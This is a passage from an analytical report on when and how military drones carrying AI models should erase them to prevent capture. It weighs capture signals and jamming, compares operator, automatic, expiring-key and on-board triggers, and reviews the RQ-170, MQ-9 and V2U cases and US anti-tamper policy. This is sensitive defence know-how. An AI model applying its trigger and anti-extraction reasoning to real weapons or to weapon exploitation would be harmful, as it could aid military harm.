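| The signals are independent | 64 of 100 | 63 of 9,900 | 50% |
| Every drone that lands off route has also lost its link | 80 of 100 | 396 of 9,900 | 17% |

When jamming causes both the lost link and the off-route landing, the lost link adds no evidence of capture beyond the landing. A device that multiplies the signals' likelihood ratios anyway will overestimate the probability of capture, and the error grows with each extra symptom of jamming. If lost navigation has a ratio of 4, multiplying all three ratios gives a probability of 80 percent, though the true figure may still be 17 percent. If a missed capture is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the device should erase its model only above 25 percent, so here it would erase the model when it should have waited.

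The remedy is to count the jamming once. A radio can measure the noise on its own frequencies. When the noise is high, a lost link is close to certain whether or not anyone is about to take the vehicle, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. The jamming itself is still some evidence of capture, because an adversary has to be within range to do it. If captures are three times as common on jammed missions, jamming alone raises the probability of capture from 1 to 3 percent.

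The device should give the most weight to movement and an opened case, because someone normally has to be present to cause them. An adversary can also provoke erasure with signals he can produce from a distance.

### Four ways to trigger erasure

An operator can send an erase command by radio, the device can follow an automatic rule, its key can expire unless somebody renews it, or a person on board can press a switch. The table compares these four methods in three situations. The automatic rule in the table is the simplest one, which erases when the link fails, and the expiring key lasts four hours after its last renewal.

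| Design | Six hours of jamming, no capture | Capture with the link working | Capture with the link jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | Model keeps running | Erased if the operator notices in time | Not erased |
| Automatic rule | Erased needlessly | Not erased | Erased at once |
| Expiring key | Model stops after four hours | Not erased until the operator stops renewing | Erased within four hours |
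| Person on board | Model keeps running | Erased if the person is able to act | Erased if the person is able to act |

The first three designs all do badly when an adversary jams the radio and no erase command or renewal can get through. This is also when a vehicle most needs its model. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia and Ukraine want AI on drones partly to get around jamming and depend less on human operators.

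An operator can use judgement and may have other sources of information, such as a second drone overhead. But the operator's command needs a working radio on the machine, and the machine may be damaged, upside down or in a metal-sided truck.

Mercury Systems' *Protecting drones in the event of compromise or capture* promotes automatic erasure, using electronics that neutralise a drone's data "the moment they lose contact or detect tampering". In the example, a lost link alone gives a 5 percent probability of capture and an opened case alone gives 67 percent, so a rule that treats them alike would erase far too often in a jammed area. An automatic rule can do much better if it combines several signals and allows for jamming, but its designers have to estimate the likelihood ratios, and few owners have enough captures on record to do that well.

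Expiring keys also exist in some form. General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Encryption for Unmanned Systems* (2015) lists "Heartbeat Signal Zeroize" among its remote methods, a name that suggests erasure when a regular signal stops. Petrie and Aarne describe similar firmware for AI chips, which stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorises it to continue. This is easy to arrange in a data centre, where a missed renewal normally means a fault that a technician can fix the same day.

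The key must last longer than the longest loss of contact through which the vehicle has to keep working, but not as long as a captor needs to extract the model. If jamming can last six hours and extraction takes a day, a key that lasts 12 hours meets both conditions. If extraction takes only two hours, no key lifetime can meet both. Expiry also depends on the device's clock. Petrie and Aarne require accurate timekeeping in their system, and on a captured vehicle the clock must also resist a captor's attempts to slow it or turn it back.

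Short flights avoid most of the difficulty. A drone that flies for 40 minutes can carry a key that expires an hour after launch. The key needs no renewal in flight, so jamming cannot block its renewal. If the drone comes down after 20 minutes, the captor has 40 minutes to find it, reach it and break in. A ground vehicle on a three-day patrol would need a three-day key, which gives little protection.

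Unlike the other designs, a person on board can tell the owner's recovery team from the enemy's, and jamming does not affect a manual switch. But the person may be dead, unconscious or running for cover, and the crews of Pueblo and the EP-3E show that people with full authority to destroy secrets can start late or leave the work unfinished. Putting someone aboard solely to guard the secrets would defeat the purpose of an unmanned vehicle.

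### The RQ-170 in Iran, 2011

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a US stealth drone that the CIA used to gather intelligence on Iran. Officials told the press that controllers lost contact with one on 29 November 2011 (Government Executive, *Officials*, 2011). Iran announced on 4 December that it had the aircraft, and four days later it showed the drone on television, nearly intact.

Press accounts disagree about how the drone was supposed to respond to a lost link. According to Dawn (2011), it had instructions to return to base. The robotics expert Peter Singer, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011), thought it would circle or land. Government Executive's *Drone was gathering intelligence when it went down in Iran* (2011) adds that such drones were "thought to be" able to destroy themselves after losing contact, which is why US officials at first doubted Iran's claim. The television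 pictures showed that this drone had not blown itself up.

The software safeguards may have worked better than the explosives. Officials said that several programs on board would corrupt themselves unless someone properly interrogated the aircraft's communications equipment at certain points, which makes them an early form of expiring secret. But the officials did not know which programs had done so. A captured machine usually cannot report that it has erased anything, so its owner has to presume a compromise even when expiry has worked. Officials worried most about the encryption software, because they could change the codes but could not undo the disclosure of its logic.

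According to Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011), the United States then considered raiding the site to recover the aircraft, sending a team to blow it up, or launching an air strike. It did none of these, because an attack on Iranian soil might have started a war, and Iranian troops soon found the site. A trigger that depends on someone reaching the wreck is too slow and can do far more harm than a false alarm.

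The reason the aircraft came down is still disputed. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran first jammed the link, which put the drone on autopilot. He said Iranian specialists then sent false navigation signals so that it landed in Iran, at what its instruments registered as its home base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. John Kirby, then a Pentagon spokesman, told reporters that there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", according to ABC News, and American specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the beast?* doubted that Iran had the skill. The engineer is a single anonymous source with good reason to boast. The intact landing does not confirm his account, since an ordinary lost-link landing would look the same.

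Whether or not his account is true, it shows a weakness in the list of signals. In his version, the drone would have registered a lost link and then a normal arrival. With the invented ratios, a device on board would have calculated a 5 percent probability of capture in the air, then gone back to 1 percent on the ground, just as Iranian troops were coming to collect the drone. An apparent landing at home should therefore lower the estimate only if something other than satellite navigation confirms the location. A camera can compare the ground with stored pictures, or a ground crew can send a code over a short-range radio.

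### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea, 2023

Conditions were much better for a remote command on 14 March 2023, when a US MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven drone, was flying at 25,000 feet in international airspace south-west of Crimea. Citing US officials, Martinez (2023) reports in *Russian fighter collides with US drone, forced down close to Ukraine* that two Russian fighters made 19 close passes over at least half an hour and sprayed fuel on the drone during the last three or four. On the final pass, one of them struck the propeller. The controllers briefly lost contact, regained it and glided the drone into the sea. Russia denied that its aircraft had touched the drone.

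Two unnamed US officials told CNN that operators erased the drone's sensitive software by remote command as it went down, according to WHDH's *US military releases footage of Russian fighter jet forcing down American drone*. Kirby, by then at the White House, was less specific. He said that the United States had taken steps "to protect our equities", according to a CNN report carried by KSL NewsRadio, and that it had made it impossible for Russia to learn anything of intelligence value from the remains, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023). Nobody has published what the operators erased or how they confirmed it. The claim is plausible because the link was working and the US military's footage shows the camera operating again after the collision, but the officials who made it had an interest in playing down the loss.

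The operators also had about 25 minutes, far more than it takes to erase keys, if the drone was still near 25,000 feet and descended at 1,000 feet a minute. They were about to lose the drone in the sea anyway, so erasing its software would do no further harm. They only had to consider whether Russia might recover the wreck, not whether anyone meant to capture the drone.

Russia probably did recover some debris. A Crimean news outlet cited a source close to Russia's Defence Ministry who said Russia had raised debris from 900 metres of water. That is less than half the 6,000 feet (about 1,830 metres) at which the EP-3E's squadron allowed crews to leave secrets aboard, so the squadron's old rule would also have called for destruction here.

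The two losses differ mainly in what failed first. The MQ-9's propeller failed before its radio, so the operators could give an order and probably carry it out. The RQ-170's link failed first, and after that nobody in the United States could do anything to the aircraft remotely.

### AI drones recovered in Ukraine, 2025

The clearest examples of AI models in enemy hands come from Russian strike drones recovered in Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 9 June 2025) describes the V2U, which Ukraine's military intelligence service had examined. The service said the drone can find and choose targets on its own. Its computer contains a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for running AI models. It also has a 128-gigabyte drive for terrain images, which the drone compares with its camera's view, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence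 details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that manual control runs through a Ukrainian mobile-phone network.

These reports establish what hardware Ukraine obtained but not whether the drone tried to erase anything. If the intelligence service read the terrain images from the drive, no trigger had erased them. If it inferred their purpose from the camera and the size of the drive, the data may have been erased. The claims about autonomy are similarly uncertain. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that the drone's independence depends on how well its makers trained the models, which a photograph of the wreck cannot show. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by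 Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a Ukrainian official's claim that another Russian drone, the Shahed MS001, uses the same module to identify targets by itself.

Every signal in the list except impact and an opened case is hard to apply to the V2U. It navigates by camera in a heavily jammed area, so losing its link or navigation signal is normal. It is also a one-way weapon, so it rarely lands intact unless something has gone wrong. Its warhead usually destroys the computer if it explodes, so the drones an adversary recovers tend to be those whose warheads failed to explode.

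An expiring key would suit such a drone. The launch crew knows roughly how long the flight should last, and nobody expects the drone back, so the owner would lose nothing if the key expired soon after landing. Overwriting the drive would take minutes, and the impact might have damaged the computer that has to do it.

### What US policy requires

American policy leaves protection against capture mainly to a weapon's designers. The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015, last amended December 2020) defines anti-tamper work as engineering to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, roughly the parts of a weapon system that give US forces a technical advantage. Programmes must match their protection to the consequences of a compromise and to how exposed the system is likely to be, which are close to L and p in the threshold formula. The directive has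 no counterpart to K beyond a general requirement that protection be cost-effective. It does not mention false alarms, and it leaves the choice of trigger to each programme.

The directive affects allies through exports because the Pentagon must confirm that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before selling it abroad. An allied army may therefore operate US equipment with modules that its own technicians cannot open, and it could have to send a module back to the United States after a false alarm.

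A separate national policy, CNSS Policy No. 28, sets minimum criteria for unmanned systems that handle national-security information, according to MeriTalk's *Data Security in Unmanned Operations Considerations and Solutions*.

Recent policy has reduced the checks on small drones. In July 2025 the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) exempted nearly all drones weighing up to 55 pounds from airworthiness and material-release requirements, the reviews normally done before equipment reaches troops. The U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026) accepts that buying such drones quickly and in large numbers means taking "more cybersecurity risk". A drone that never connects to the military network needs no security authorisation. Colonels who buy drones must ensure that the data aboard is protected,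 but the guidance does not specify how and has no rule on tampering or erasure.

That policy is reasonable for cheap drones that carry public models, but not for one that carries a recogniser trained on secret images. The Army excluded intelligence-collecting drones from the guidance, but the guidance would still cover a strike drone with such a recogniser.

The U.S. Congress has begun to treat AI models as worth protecting in their own right. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to write a security framework that protects the AI it acquires, including model weights, against tampering and theft. The requirements will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the models, and the Pentagon must weigh them against how much they would slow AI development. A status report to Congress was due in mid-June 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*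 (2025) requires a cybersecurity policy for military AI on the same timetable and a report by 31 August 2026.

Section 1513 requires protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security. A contractor could meet that standard for a drone with a remote command, an automatic rule or an expiring key. The law does not specify how likely capture must be before the drone erases its model, or who should make that decision when radio contact is lost.
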